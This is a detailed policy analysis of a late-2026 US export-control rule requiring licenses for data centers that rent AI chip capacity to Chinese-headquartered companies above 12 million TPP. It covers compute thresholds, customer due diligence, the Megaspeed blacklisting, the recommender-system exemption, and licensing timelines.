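In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, then one of the strongest models that anyone could download. DeepSeek reported that training it took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. On 758 of these chips, just over the threshold, the same work would take 3,678 hours, or about 153 days. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, about 32 million TPP, and finished in around two months. The reported chip-hours leave out earlier research and trial runs, so a company starting from nothing would need more computing time.

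Improving an existing model can take much less computing power. DeepSeek made its well-known reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and learns from the ones that work. DeepSeek reported in a 2025 paper in *Nature* that this extra training took about 147,000 chip-hours, most of them on a cluster of 512 H800s. Such a cluster has a TPP of about 8.1 million. A Chinese company that already had a base model could therefore repeat this training on rented foreign chips and stay below the threshold.

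The threshold also allows a fairly large service. DeepSeek reported that it used an average of about 1,800 H800s over one day in February 2025 to serve all V3 and R1 users. A customer just under the threshold would have about two-fifths of that capacity.

A customer at the threshold could not practically train a frontier model from scratch. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations per second. Large training runs typically achieve around 40 percent of the peak, which leaves about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), a think tank's analysis of the AI Diffusion Rule, puts the training of GPT-4 and other leading models of 2023 and early 2024 at about 10²⁵ operations. That would take the customer nearly 13 months, and the 10²⁶ operations that the Diffusion Rule treated as the frontier would take more than ten years.

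Newer models have taken more computing to train. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 53 years of computing at the threshold. Developers seldom publish these totals, but the largest models of 2026 have probably used more. Training at 8 bits could cut the times by up to half, but Grok 4 would still take about 26 years or more.

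The threshold is well below the computing power a company needs to compete at the frontier, but a customer that stays below it and is willing to wait several months could still train a model that is good by 2024 standards. Developers have since learned to train better models with the same computing power, so 153 days on 758 chips would now produce a better model than DeepSeek-V3.

### Which sites count together

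The threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites whose network lets them pool resources, share work and keep copies of the same data, so that they function as one. An ordinary internet connection is presumably not enough, since every data center has one. The description does not mention ownership, so two sites that share work in this way could count together even if they have different owners, and having the same owner might not be enough to link them.

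Suppose an operator has 400 H100s in Johor, Malaysia, and another 400 on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam, and rents all of them to one Chinese company. Each site supplies 6.3 million TPP. If the operator's software sends the company's jobs to whichever site has free chips, and both sites hold copies of the company's data, the sites are linked. Their total is 12.7 million TPP, and the operator needs the data-center license. If the two sites run separately, neither reaches the threshold.

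Now suppose that the Chinese company rents only half of the 800 chips and Indonesian banks use the rest. Only the computing power that goes to D:5 or Macau companies counts, so the total should be 6.3 million TPP even if the sites are linked. But the operator has to be able to show that the chips are divided this way. If every customer's jobs can run on any of the 800 chips, the Chinese company arguably has access to all of them. A firm software limit might answer that objection, and a separate set of machines would answer it better. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing for D:5 or Macau companies from the rest.

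### Which customers count together

It is less clear whether the operator must add up the computing power that all its D:5 or Macau customers rent. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s at one site, each has 4.7 million TPP, and together they have 14.2 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers to the customer both as "an entity", which suggests a separate count for each customer, and as "companies", which suggests a combined count. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* also uses "an entity".

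Both readings have awkward results. If each customer's computing power is counted separately, a data center could rent 700 H100s to each of 14 Chinese companies, about 155 million TPP in total, without a license. A Chinese group could also avoid the requirement by dividing its order among its subsidiaries, unless BIS treated them as one customer. If the customers' computing power is added together, a cloud provider that rents one server with eight H100s to each of 100 small Chinese customers would need a license, even though none of those customers could train a large model.

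The combined count fits the control better, because the license is for chips going to a data center and the supplier has to assess how much computing power that data center will provide. It is also the safer assumption, because an operator that provides less than 12 million TPP to all its D:5 and Macau customers combined is below the threshold on either reading.

### Capacity contracted or capacity used

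If a customer reserves 1,000 chips and leaves half of them idle, there are three reasons to count all 1,000, or 15.8 million TPP. BIS's term, "access", fits what the customer can use better than what it does use. TPP measures a chip's peak speed, whether or not the chip is busy. And a supplier has to judge how the chips will be used before shipping them, when there may be a contract but there is no record of usage.

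Many cloud customers, however, don't reserve chips but start machines as needed and pay by the hour. Such a customer might use 50 chips on most days and 800 for one afternoon. TPP measures computing speed, not total work, so on a literal reading the customer would pass the threshold that afternoon with a few thousand chip-hours of work. Another customer could run 757 chips continuously for a year without passing it, using about 6.6 million chip-hours, more than twice what training DeepSeek-V3 required. An operator can at least prevent accidental crossings by capping the number of chips that a D:5 or Macau company can run at the same time, and by applying for a license before raising the cap.

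### Whether 12 million is the right number

BIS justifies the threshold by saying that this much computing power can train or run advanced models. That would also be true at half or twice the level, so it doesn't explain why BIS chose 12 million. There has been little public criticism of the number in the first weeks, and Morrison Foerster only suggests that companies comment on it.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which also set limits in total processing performance (TPP), drew stronger objections. The US chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), called it "poorly calibrated" and complained that the government had written it without formally consulting the industry. The association could make the same complaint about consultation again, since the November rule took effect before the comment period.

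The new threshold of 12 million TPP is small compared with the limits in the Diffusion Rule. According to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, that rule would have given each country in its middle tier a quota of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The new threshold is 1.5 percent of that quota. JD Supra, which publishes law firms' notes, reports that under a license exception for close US allies, buyers would have had to certify their plans to BIS in advance only for shipments above 253 million TPP. A buyer in most other countries could have imported up to 26.9 million TPP a year under an exception for small orders. But these allowances were for buyers that BIS trusted more than it trusts Chinese companies, so they don't show that 12 million is too low.

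A better argument that the threshold is too low is that it covers a lot of ordinary business. DeepSeek valued its chip time at $2 per chip per hour, and at that price 758 chips cost about $13 million a year. Many companies that don't want to train an advanced model spend that much on computing. A Chinese drug company could need 800 chips, and its supplier would have to wait for BIS to decide on a license.

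The R1 example supports the opposite view, that a limit allowing 512 H800s is too high if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from training any capable model on rented chips. The limit also allows a customer to run many copies of a model that someone else has already trained, which could be enough for some of the uses that worry BIS, such as cyber-espionage.

The larger weakness seems to be that the rule counts computing power only within a single data center or linked group, which lowering the threshold would not fix. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators, for a total of 55 million TPP, and none of the five would exceed the threshold. The company would not need false names or hidden ownership, and the operators might not know of each other's contracts. If BIS halved the threshold, the company could rent from ten operators instead.

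Splitting an order among several sites can slow training, because chips training one model have to exchange results constantly, and connections between distant sites are much slower than those inside a building. Researchers are reducing this slowdown. In 2023 a Google DeepMind team used a method called DiLoCo to show that separate groups of chips could train a language model while communicating 500 times less than usual. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on machines spread over three continents. Both models were far smaller than DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, so these results don't show that five rented sites could match one large cluster.

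If a customer joined the five sites with its own software, they might also count as linked data centers, and the operators would then need licenses if they knew about the connection. But much AI work, such as answering users' questions, producing training data or testing different designs, can be done at separate sites that exchange little data. For these purposes, five clusters of 700 chips are nearly as useful as one of 3,500.

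As chips improve, operators will reach the fixed threshold with smaller orders, so more operators will need to apply for a license. The threshold of 12 million TPP equals 95 servers of eight H100s each, but only about one rack of Rubin chips. The Diffusion Rule dealt with this kind of growth by raising some of its limits on a schedule through 2027. The threshold will also become stricter for a Chinese company trying to keep up with leading developers, because those developers train on more computing power each year. More efficient training methods, however, let that company do more with the same TPP.

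Some of the growth in TPP is also misleading. The B300 scores 60,000 because of its speed at 4 bits, which is useful mainly for running models. At 8 bits, a more common choice for training, it is about as fast as the B200 and would score 36,000. A customer with 201 B300s is over the threshold and one with 457 H100s is well below it, but they can do about the same amount of 8-bit training. A Chinese company that wants to train a model without its supplier needing a license can therefore do more 8-bit training with the older chips.

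## Finding out who the customer is

An operator can count its own chips, but it relies on others to find out who is using them. The data-center license requirement applies only if a supplier knows enough about the customer, and it depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. A reseller or a newly registered company in Singapore can make both locations hard to determine.

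### What counts as knowing

Knowledge in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, so BIS can infer knowledge if a person consciously disregarded known facts or willfully avoided learning them. A sales manager disregards a fact if he reads in a customer's loan papers that a Hangzhou company owns the customer and books the order anyway. Telling the sales team not to ask for the loan papers would be willful avoidance.

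Under BIS's standing advice, an exporter may accept what a customer says about itself unless there are warning signs or the regulations expressly require more. If a warning sign appears, the exporter has to look into it, and if the doubt remains, it should hold the shipment or apply for a license.

The new rule seems to require more than this. In its summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells chip exporters, data-center operators and foreign foundries to carry out "robust due diligence" on the companies they serve. The checks must cover any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in a D:5 country or Macau. On that wording, a supplier must ask who owns the customer even if there is no warning sign. The license requirement itself still depends on knowledge, so a supplier that checks properly and is deceived has a defense. A supplier that never checked is in a much worse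 position, because BIS can argue that it was avoiding the facts.

The checks also cover more than the license test does. They should find a shareholder in Shanghai who owns 5 percent of the customer, for example, but that stake doesn't make the customer a D:5 company.

BIS's older list of warning signs includes a buyer who won't say what the goods are for, an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business, and a freight company named as the final destination. In May 2025 BIS added signs specific to AI chips, such as a buyer who had received none before October 2022, or a data center operator that can't show it has enough power and cooling. Most of these signs suggest that someone plans to move the chips elsewhere. An operator that rents chips to a Chinese company may show none of them, since it has a real building and the chips stay inside. For rentals, more useful signs would probably be a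 reseller that takes a whole hall but won't name its customers, a Chinese company that pays the reseller's bills, or an order just under 12 million TPP.

### Headquarters and ultimate parent

The test for a D:5 or Macau company comes from the headquarters license, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced on November 17, 2023. Some exporters later wondered whether BIS had suspended the test when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, confirms that the test still applies. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that this is because the test predates the Diffusion Rule.

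A company's place of registration doesn't settle whether it meets the test. Alibaba's parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands, but its managers run it from Hangzhou. In ordinary usage, a headquarters is where senior managers direct the business, and an ultimate parent is the company at the top of the chain of ownership.

The founders' nationality doesn't matter to the test. If the Chinese founders of a Singapore-registered firm live in Singapore, run the firm from there and own the shares themselves, the firm has no Chinese headquarters and no parent company. If they and most of the managers work in Shenzhen, and the Singapore office consists of a secretary and a mailbox, the real headquarters is probably in Shenzhen. A registry extract looks the same in both cases, but employment records, office leases and the location of board meetings would show the difference.

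A minority stake does not usually make a Chinese shareholder the parent. If a Chinese internet group owns 20 percent of an Indonesian company and an Indonesian family owns the rest, the family controls the company. But a 35 percent stake can be enough for control if nobody else has more than 3 percent, or if the Chinese shareholder can appoint most of the directors. Because the duty is to look for "control" as well as ownership, a supplier should read the shareholders' agreement and not only the list of shareholders.

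A joint venture owned half by a Chinese company and half by a Malaysian one is harder to classify, because neither partner has a majority. BIS's Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extends restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm that they own 50 percent or more of. The rule doesn't cover Chinese owners in general, but by its 50 percent standard the joint venture would count as Chinese. An exporter that can't work out the percentage also needs a license under the rule, according to Reed Smith's *BIS adopts 50% rule to cover affiliates of listed entities*. BIS suspended the rule in November 2025, and the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until January 10, 2027. A supplier to the joint venture would still be wise to treat it as a D:5 company, or ask BIS.

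A customer may also move its headquarters, as the AI company Manus did when it left China for Singapore in 2025. If the managers really move and no Chinese parent remains above them, the company should fall outside the test from then on. The supplier has to check both conditions, and a move shortly before a large order deserves more questions. The supplier also has to ask whom the work is for, because a relocated company that trains models for its former sister company in Beijing is providing access "for" a D:5 company.

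### One order, from chipmaker to developer

Suppose an American chipmaker supplies 1,000 H100s (15.8 million TPP) to a server maker in Taiwan. A distributor in Singapore buys the finished servers and sells them to an operator in Malaysia. The operator rents them all to a cloud reseller in Singapore, whose only customer is an AI developer in Shenzhen. Leaving aside the separate country license for Malaysia, each party's position under the data-center license is roughly as follows.

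| Party | What it can find out | Records that would show it | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Who buys the servers and where they will go; seldom who will rent them | Order forms, end-user statements, warranty and software registrations | Shipping with knowledge of the planned rental |
| Server maker | The delivery site and the size of the installation | Delivery addresses, installation plans, service contracts | The same |
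| Distributor | The operator's owners, and where its money comes from | Registry extracts, bank references, loan agreements | The same, and passing on statements it knows are false |
| Malaysian operator | The reseller's owners, the number of chips rented and some of the traffic | Rental contract, payments, access logs, requests for technical help | Supplying the reseller with knowledge of the developer |
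| Cloud reseller | The developer's identity and headquarters | Customer accounts, identity checks, invoices | Making the transfer or causing it; lying to the operator |
| Shenzhen developer | Everything | Its own accounts and ownership records | Causing or helping with a violation |

The companies at the bottom of the table have the best information about the user, but the US has the most leverage over those at the top. The chipmaker has lawyers, American assets and a lot to lose, but four other companies stand between it and the developer. The developer is the user, but it has little to fear from an American court unless its managers travel.

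The contract between the operator and the reseller is the most important place to check. If the operator asks for the users' names and the reseller supplies forged papers naming Singaporean banks, the operator probably lacks knowledge, and the reseller has made a false statement in connection with an export-controlled item. If the operator doesn't ask, even though one unknown firm is renting 1,000 chips, BIS has a good argument that the operator avoided finding out.

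In a third case, the operator finds out who the customer is only after service has begun. For example, three months into the contract, an engineer in Shenzhen might ask the help desk about a failed server and sign the message with the developer's name. The operator had no knowledge of the developer when it provided the capacity, and the use of the chips hasn't changed since. But the EAR also prohibit anyone from using, servicing or financing an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred in connection with it. If the reseller broke the rules, the operator can't safely keep the machines running for it and should stop the service and contact BIS.

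Technical records are of limited use in identifying the customer. An access log shows the network address a connection came from, but the developer can route its connection through a computer in Singapore. An operator that rents out whole machines may not see what programs run on them. Invoices and bank transfers are harder to disguise over a long contract, because somebody has to pay about $1.5 million a month for 1,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour.

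BIS already requires a more direct record of remote users under its January 2026 policy on sales to China. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters must give BIS a list of intended remote users that are located in any of eight places, including China, Macau and Russia, or have an ultimate parent there. A similar list, passed up the chain from the reseller, would give the operator and the distributor something definite to rely on, but its accuracy would depend on the reseller's honesty.

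### The Megaspeed case

US officials were most focused on Megaspeed International when the rule came out. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) traces the company's history through Singapore's company registry. Megaspeed began in September 2015 as 7Road International. In March 2023 it took its present name and its ownership passed to Huang Le Limited. In November 2023 a newly formed Singapore company, Swiftdata, became its sole owner. The registry lists one director for both Megaspeed and Swiftdata, a Singaporean named Tan Yong Pong.

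On paper, Megaspeed was a Singaporean company with a Singaporean parent and a Singaporean director. To apply the ultimate-parent test, a seller would have had to find out who was behind Swiftdata. The registry also did not reliably show who ran the business. Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, was a director only from March to November 2023, but US agents interviewed her as Megaspeed's chief executive in June 2025. Megaspeed says she left that August.

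Bloomberg, which Liang cites, calculated that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. It described the company as a spinoff of a Chinese gaming business that had become the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. A new name, two changes of owner in one year and an enormous order in an unfamiliar industry should have prompted questions, though they don't prove anything by themselves. CoreWeave, for example, started out mining cryptocurrency and is now a large American AI cloud company. Swiftdata changed its registered address in April 2026, and reporters who visited in November found an interior design firm there, but this came too late to warn anybody.

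The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave the official chronology in a joint statement on November 16. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Also in June, BIS agents and Singaporean police or other law enforcement officials inspected Megaspeed in person. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Bloomberg's import total covers the five months after Nvidia decided to stop selling, but the total alone doesn't show whether any chips arrived in those months, or from whom.

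The departments refer only to "potential export control violations". The suspicion officials have discussed most is that Nvidia chips went on to China. By contrast, BIS's published position had been that renting chips to Chinese customers from Malaysia was not an export. If Megaspeed's real headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, deliveries to it since November 2023 needed a headquarters license, regardless of where the chips ended up. The joint statement does not claim that either was in China.

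Commerce's handling of the case is disputed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times account that the inquiry stalled. According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), unnamed officials told the newspaper that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025, citing permission from the head of BIS, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book".

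Nvidia was one of the companies that had to judge whether Megaspeed was a safe customer.

Hours after his return, Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed, as *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports. BIS filed the decision in Washington on Monday, November 23, when it was already November 24 in Singapore. It added seven companies to the Entity List, its list of foreign parties that need a license to receive American goods:

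- Megaspeed International, its parent Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions, all in Singapore
- MSFusion, Speedmatrix and a second Megaspeed International, in Malaysia
- Megaspeed (Thailand)

Apex belongs to Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, according to Liang.

All seven now need a license for every item subject to the EAR, including spare parts, and BIS will refuse applications by default. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not find that any diversion had taken place. Prosecutors had made no charges public by December 1, according to Public Trust Tracker. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and said on November 12 that it had hired a US law firm to count its chips and review its compliance.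 Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will use all legal avenues to defend itself. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has said that his government's investigation continues and that he doesn't want companies to use Singapore "as a conduit" around US controls, but he did not accuse Megaspeed of doing so.

BIS had to name each subsidiary because the Affiliates Rule is suspended. If Swiftdata set up an eighth company, the listing would not automatically cover it. A seller that recognized Swiftdata as the owner would have a strong warning sign, but it would first have to check who owned the new company.

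### Penalties and inspections

A person who willfully violates the EAR faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. BIS can also impose civil fines without a criminal trial, up to about $374,000 per violation (as adjusted for inflation in 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. An illegal sale of 1,000 H100s at $30,000 each could therefore bring a civil fine of $60 million. The maximum is less certain for an operator that rents chips it already owns to a Chinese customer, because there is no sale price. If the transaction were valued at a year's rent for 1,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour, the maximum would be about $35 million.

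BIS does impose fines on this scale. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making machines, agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of its unlicensed shipments to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. According to the joint statement on Megaspeed, export-control penalties have risen eighteenfold since the Biden administration, and 17 people have been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations. The eighteenfold figure is hard to interpret, because BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023, under Biden, so an eighteenfold rise in total fines would mean more than $5 billion. The charges show that prosecutors take chip smuggling seriously, but smuggling leaves evidence, such as missing chips and false shipping papers, that an unlicensed rental may not.

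BIS has few staff for the amount it has to monitor. In 2025 it had fewer than 600 employees and about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress has since raised its budget by more than a fifth, but hiring and training new officers takes time. Officers abroad also have no police powers in Malaysia or Singapore, so they need the local government's cooperation, as they did in the Megaspeed inspection.

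An inspector at a data center can count the servers, compare serial numbers with the sales records and see whether the machines are running. These checks are a good way to find out whether someone has sent chips to China, but they reveal almost nothing about who is using the chips over the network. Nvidia's software for confirming a chip's location has the same limit, because a rented chip stays where it is supposed to be. To identify the user, the inspector needs the operator's contracts, payment records and logs. If there is a reseller, the inspector also needs its records, which may be in another country. Nvidia said in October 2025 that it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted its products. Even if that was right, the finding could not have shown Nvidia who was using the chips remotely.

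### Can BIS police the rule?

There is a fair case that regulators can't find out who the customer is. Looking at a data center doesn't reveal who uses its chips, the number of resellers can grow faster than the number of inspectors, and a customer can change its corporate address in an afternoon. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) lists enforcement capacity among the rule's open problems. Even though Megaspeed was the biggest buyer in its region, 17 months passed between the inspection and the blacklisting.

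BIS doesn't need to catch most violators if the companies with the most chips are afraid to break the rule. A large operator has to buy a new generation of chips every year or two, and nearly all of them are subject to the EAR. If BIS blacklisted the operator, losing access to those chips would ruin it faster than a fine would. Lenders worry about this too, because they often take the chips as security, and a blacklisted borrower can't easily replace broken parts or raise money for an upgrade. The ban on knowingly financing a violation also gives banks a reason to ask who the tenants are. BIS can easily carry out the threat, because it can blacklist a company for posing a risk, without proving a violation.

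This reply seems right about operators with public shareholders, bank loans and many customers, which would give up a great deal for one Chinese contract. It is much weaker for a company set up to serve a single customer. Such a company may not care about the next generation of chips, and if the customer also supplies the money, no outside lender is checking. Size doesn't separate the two types, as Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports shows. A chip seller could learn more by asking how many customers an operator has and who pays for the servers.

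## Exemptions, license applications and the deadline for existing services

An operator's checks may show that a customer renting 1,000 H100s belongs to a Chinese group. The operator can keep serving that customer without a data-center license if the chips run a commercial recommender system. Otherwise, the operator must reduce the service to 12 million TPP or less, or apply to BIS for a license.

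### The exemption for recommender systems

A recommender system usually works in two steps. When someone opens a video app, one program narrows millions of videos down to a few hundred. A second program predicts how likely the person is to watch each of these, and the app shows the most likely ones. The prediction models learn from users' past behavior. Large companies retrain them constantly because tastes and videos keep changing, and this retraining can take thousands of AI chips.

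The exemption depends on how the chips are used, and it excludes systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software. Under the exemption, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, could rent foreign chips to choose videos for its users, but not to run a chatbot. The exemption applies only to the data-center license, not to the headquarters license for chips that ByteDance buys itself.

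The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts recommender systems because these functions "do not pose the same national security threat" as other uses of large amounts of computing power. That is convincing for weapons and hacking, since a model that predicts what a customer will buy can't write malicious code, but less so for disinformation, which BIS also lists among the dangers of advanced models. The ranking of a feed determines how many people see a false story. In 2024 Congress ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or face a ban, partly out of concern that China could use the app's recommendations to influence Americans. Restricting chips would do little to prevent this, however, because a company that controls a feed can slant it without extra computing power. The exemption also means BIS doesn't have to license the ordinary running of shopping and video apps that hundreds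 of millions of people outside China use.

Systems that choose content have become harder to distinguish from systems that generate it. In 2025 the Chinese video company Kuaishou described OneRec, a recommender that replaces the usual series of programs with one model built much like a language model. OneRec generates short codes that each identify a video in Kuaishou's catalog. Engineers call it a generative model, but it can only choose existing videos, so exempting it would fit BIS's reason for the exemption. A harder case is a recommender that starts from a general language model, as ByteDance's HLLM did in 2024. Adapting that model to predict clicks is arguably recommender work, but BIS wants to restrict the original training of the language model. An operator shouldn't treat that stage as exempt just because the customer plans to use the result for shopping.

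### Evidence of what the chips are doing

The operator can start with a signed statement from the customer and a contract that forbids other uses. It also needs evidence it can check, especially if the customer is known for chatbots as well as a shopping app.

The simplest precaution is to run the recommender on its own machines, with no connection to the customer's other clusters. The operator can then ask for the scheduler's records, which list each job, the program it ran, how many chips it used and for how long. The customer would need to explain a job that used 1,000 chips for six weeks.

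Patterns of use provide a second check. The load from serving recommendations rises and falls over the day with user activity, while training a large language model keeps the chips busy around the clock for weeks. Older recommenders also spend much of their time looking up stored numbers about users and products, which leaves the chips' arithmetic circuits partly idle, but this difference in idle capacity is shrinking. Kuaishou reported that OneRec used 23.7 percent of its chips' peak speed in training, more than half of the roughly 40 percent typical for large language models.

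An operator that rents out whole machines may see only their power use and network traffic. To learn more, it would need the customer's permission or an outside auditor to inspect the machines. The EAR generally require companies to keep export records for five years, and an operator that relies on the exemption would be wise to keep its usage records for as long.

A determined customer could still disguise some of its work. An operator would have a good defense if its records consistently indicated that the chips were running recommendations, but not if it relied only on the customer's word and ignored a steady load at four in the morning.

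### A social media company's mixed cluster

Suppose a Chinese social media company rents 2,000 H100s in Johor and divides them as follows.

| Use | H100s | TPP (million) | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing videos for users' feeds | 1,200 | 19.0 | Yes |
| Choosing advertisements | 200 | 3.2 | Probably |
| Finding and removing banned posts | 250 | 4.0 | Doubtful |
| Running a chatbot and a video generator | 350 | 5.5 | No |

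If the exempt work doesn't count toward the threshold, the chatbot and video generator are well below it. Removing banned posts affects what users see, but it isn't a recommendation in the ordinary sense. Adding the search for those posts brings the total to 9.5 million TPP, which is still below the threshold. Choosing advertisements seems close enough to recommending products and posts to qualify for the exemption. If BIS decided otherwise, the total would rise to 12.7 million and the operator would need a license.

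BIS could also read the exemption more strictly, so that a cluster is exempt only if it is used solely for recommendations. All 31.7 million TPP would then count. The wording fits the first reading better because BIS exempts systems, not data centers, but the operator would have to show that the division between uses is real.

That could be difficult at night, when most users are asleep and the company's engineers will want to use the idle chips. If they move 600 chips from the feed to training the chatbot between midnight and six, 950 chips will be doing non-exempt work, a total of 15 million TPP. On a literal reading, the operator would need a license before the first such night. It could avoid this by capping the chips available for non-exempt work at 757, or by putting that work on separate machines. If the customer insists on moving chips freely, the operator should apply for a license.

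### Applying for a license

The applicant for a license to export from the United States has to be a person in the country, normally the seller. For a reexport or in-country transfer, a foreign company can apply itself or through an American agent. A Malaysian operator can therefore file its own application to give chips it already owns to a Chinese customer. BIS charges no application fee.

Applicants file through BIS's online system. The application identifies the parties and lists the items, with their classifications, quantities and values. It must also describe the end use, and "data center" would not be enough. The reviewers will want to know who the D:5 or Macau company is, who owns it, how much computing power it will get and how it will use that power. If a reseller stands between the operator and that company, the application should name both. A false statement in an application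 is itself a violation, so an operator should check a reseller's account of its customers before repeating it.

BIS normally sends applications to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes up through a series of committees and could in principle reach the President. The Treasury, which BIS credits with helping to write the rule, isn't one of the usual reviewers.

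Case-by-case review means that officials start without a presumption for or against approval. BIS's account of the threat indicates that they will look for ties to the Chinese military or intelligence services, and for enough computing power to train a model useful to either. A drug company that wants 800 H100s to study proteins has a better case than an AI developer that wants 8,000 B200s for an unnamed project. The operator's record should matter too, because BIS will depend on the operator to report what the customer does.

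BIS would probably attach conditions to an approval. It could cap the customer's TPP, forbid the customer from passing access on to others, require logs and regular reports, or ask to inspect the site. Licenses normally last four years, long enough that an operator might want to replace the approved chips with faster ones, which would probably require a new application.

An executive order from 1995 requires the government to decide an application within 90 days or refer it to the President. The 90 days exclude time BIS spends waiting for the applicant to answer questions or for officials to check a foreign company. BIS took 38 days on average in fiscal year 2023, when it refused about 2 percent of nearly 38,000 applications. It was much slower by August 2025, when Reuters reported that thousands of applications were waiting and quoted an official who called the backlog the longest in more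 than three decades. Those figures cover all kinds of goods. Applications for large AI clusters with Chinese users are likely to take longer than average because they raise harder questions and officials have no earlier cases under this section to follow.

### The January 2026 terms for sales to China

BIS's policy on selling H200-class chips to China is the best indication of what conditions to expect. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that BIS now reviews applications case by case if the exports meet strict requirements, and still presumes refusal for the rest. Besides meeting the TPP limit, a chip must have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both limits, but the B200 does not.

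Several of the requirements protect American buyers. The exporter has to show that US supply is sufficient and that production for China won't take factory capacity away from American orders. Under the terms in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers receive for domestic use. If Americans bought 100,000 H200s, for example, Chinese buyers could have up to 50,000. Because the cap applies to each product separately, it tightens as American customers move on to newer chips. An independent laboratory in the United States also has to test every shipment before export. Chips brought into the country for this testing are subject to a 25 percent import tariff that President Trump imposed in the same week.

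Other requirements concern the chips' users. The exporter must describe to BIS how the buyer in China screens its customers and submit a list of remote users that covers "Infrastructure-as-a-Service" users, according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a summary by another law firm, ArentFox Schiff. Infrastructure as a service means renting the machines themselves, so the January list would apparently leave out ordinary API customers, who only send questions to a finished model. BIS could settle the doubt about such customers under the data-center license by using the same term there.

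The two policies treat the fastest chips in an oddly uneven way. BIS will presume that it should refuse an application to ship B200s to a company in China, but it will apply no such presumption if a Malaysian operator applies to rent the same chips to the same company. One reasonable argument for the difference is that an operator can cut off a remote customer in minutes, while nobody can recall a chip once it is in China. That argument fails for a finished model, because the customer can download it and keep it after losing access to the chips.

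### The calendar

The 90 days apply only to existing services, as Morrison Foerster and the other law firms explain. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) wrongly states that the rule "takes effect in 90 days," and a supplier who relied on that could break the law.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | New shipments and changes of use start to need a license |
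| December 19, 2026 | The 30-day allowance for shipments already on their way ends |
| January 19, 2027 | Public comments close |
| February 17, 2027 | Data centers with existing services must have a license to continue them |

An operator can face two of these dates at once. Suppose it has rented 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company since 2025 and ordered another 500 for the same customer. It can keep the first 1,000 running until February 17 while it seeks a license. A supplier that knows what the other 500 are for needs a license before shipping them in December. The operator also needs a license before it moves chips it already has in another hall from a Malaysian customer to the Chinese one, because that is a change of use and the 90 days don't cover it.

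To qualify for the transition, the data center must have been "providing" the computing power before publication. A contract signed in October for service due to start in January doesn't seem to qualify, nor does service to a customer who was below the threshold on November 18 and passed it a week later.

An operator must obtain its license by February 17, so it has to apply earlier. If BIS took 38 days to process the application, its average in 2023, the operator would have to apply by January 10. If BIS took the full 90 days, the operator would have had to apply on the day the rule came out. Many applications are likely to arrive at about the same time, and BIS did not promise in its notice that an operator can continue its service while its application is pending. An operator should therefore plan how to reduce the service in February if BIS has not answered by then.

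The transition may also matter to operators that rely on the recommender exemption. Morrison Foerster considers how the two interact to be a question that needs discussion. BIS introduces the exemption with "however" directly after the 90-day requirement, which suggests that the exemption applies to existing services as well as new ones. An operator that wants a firmer answer can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, which BIS is supposed to give within 30 days.

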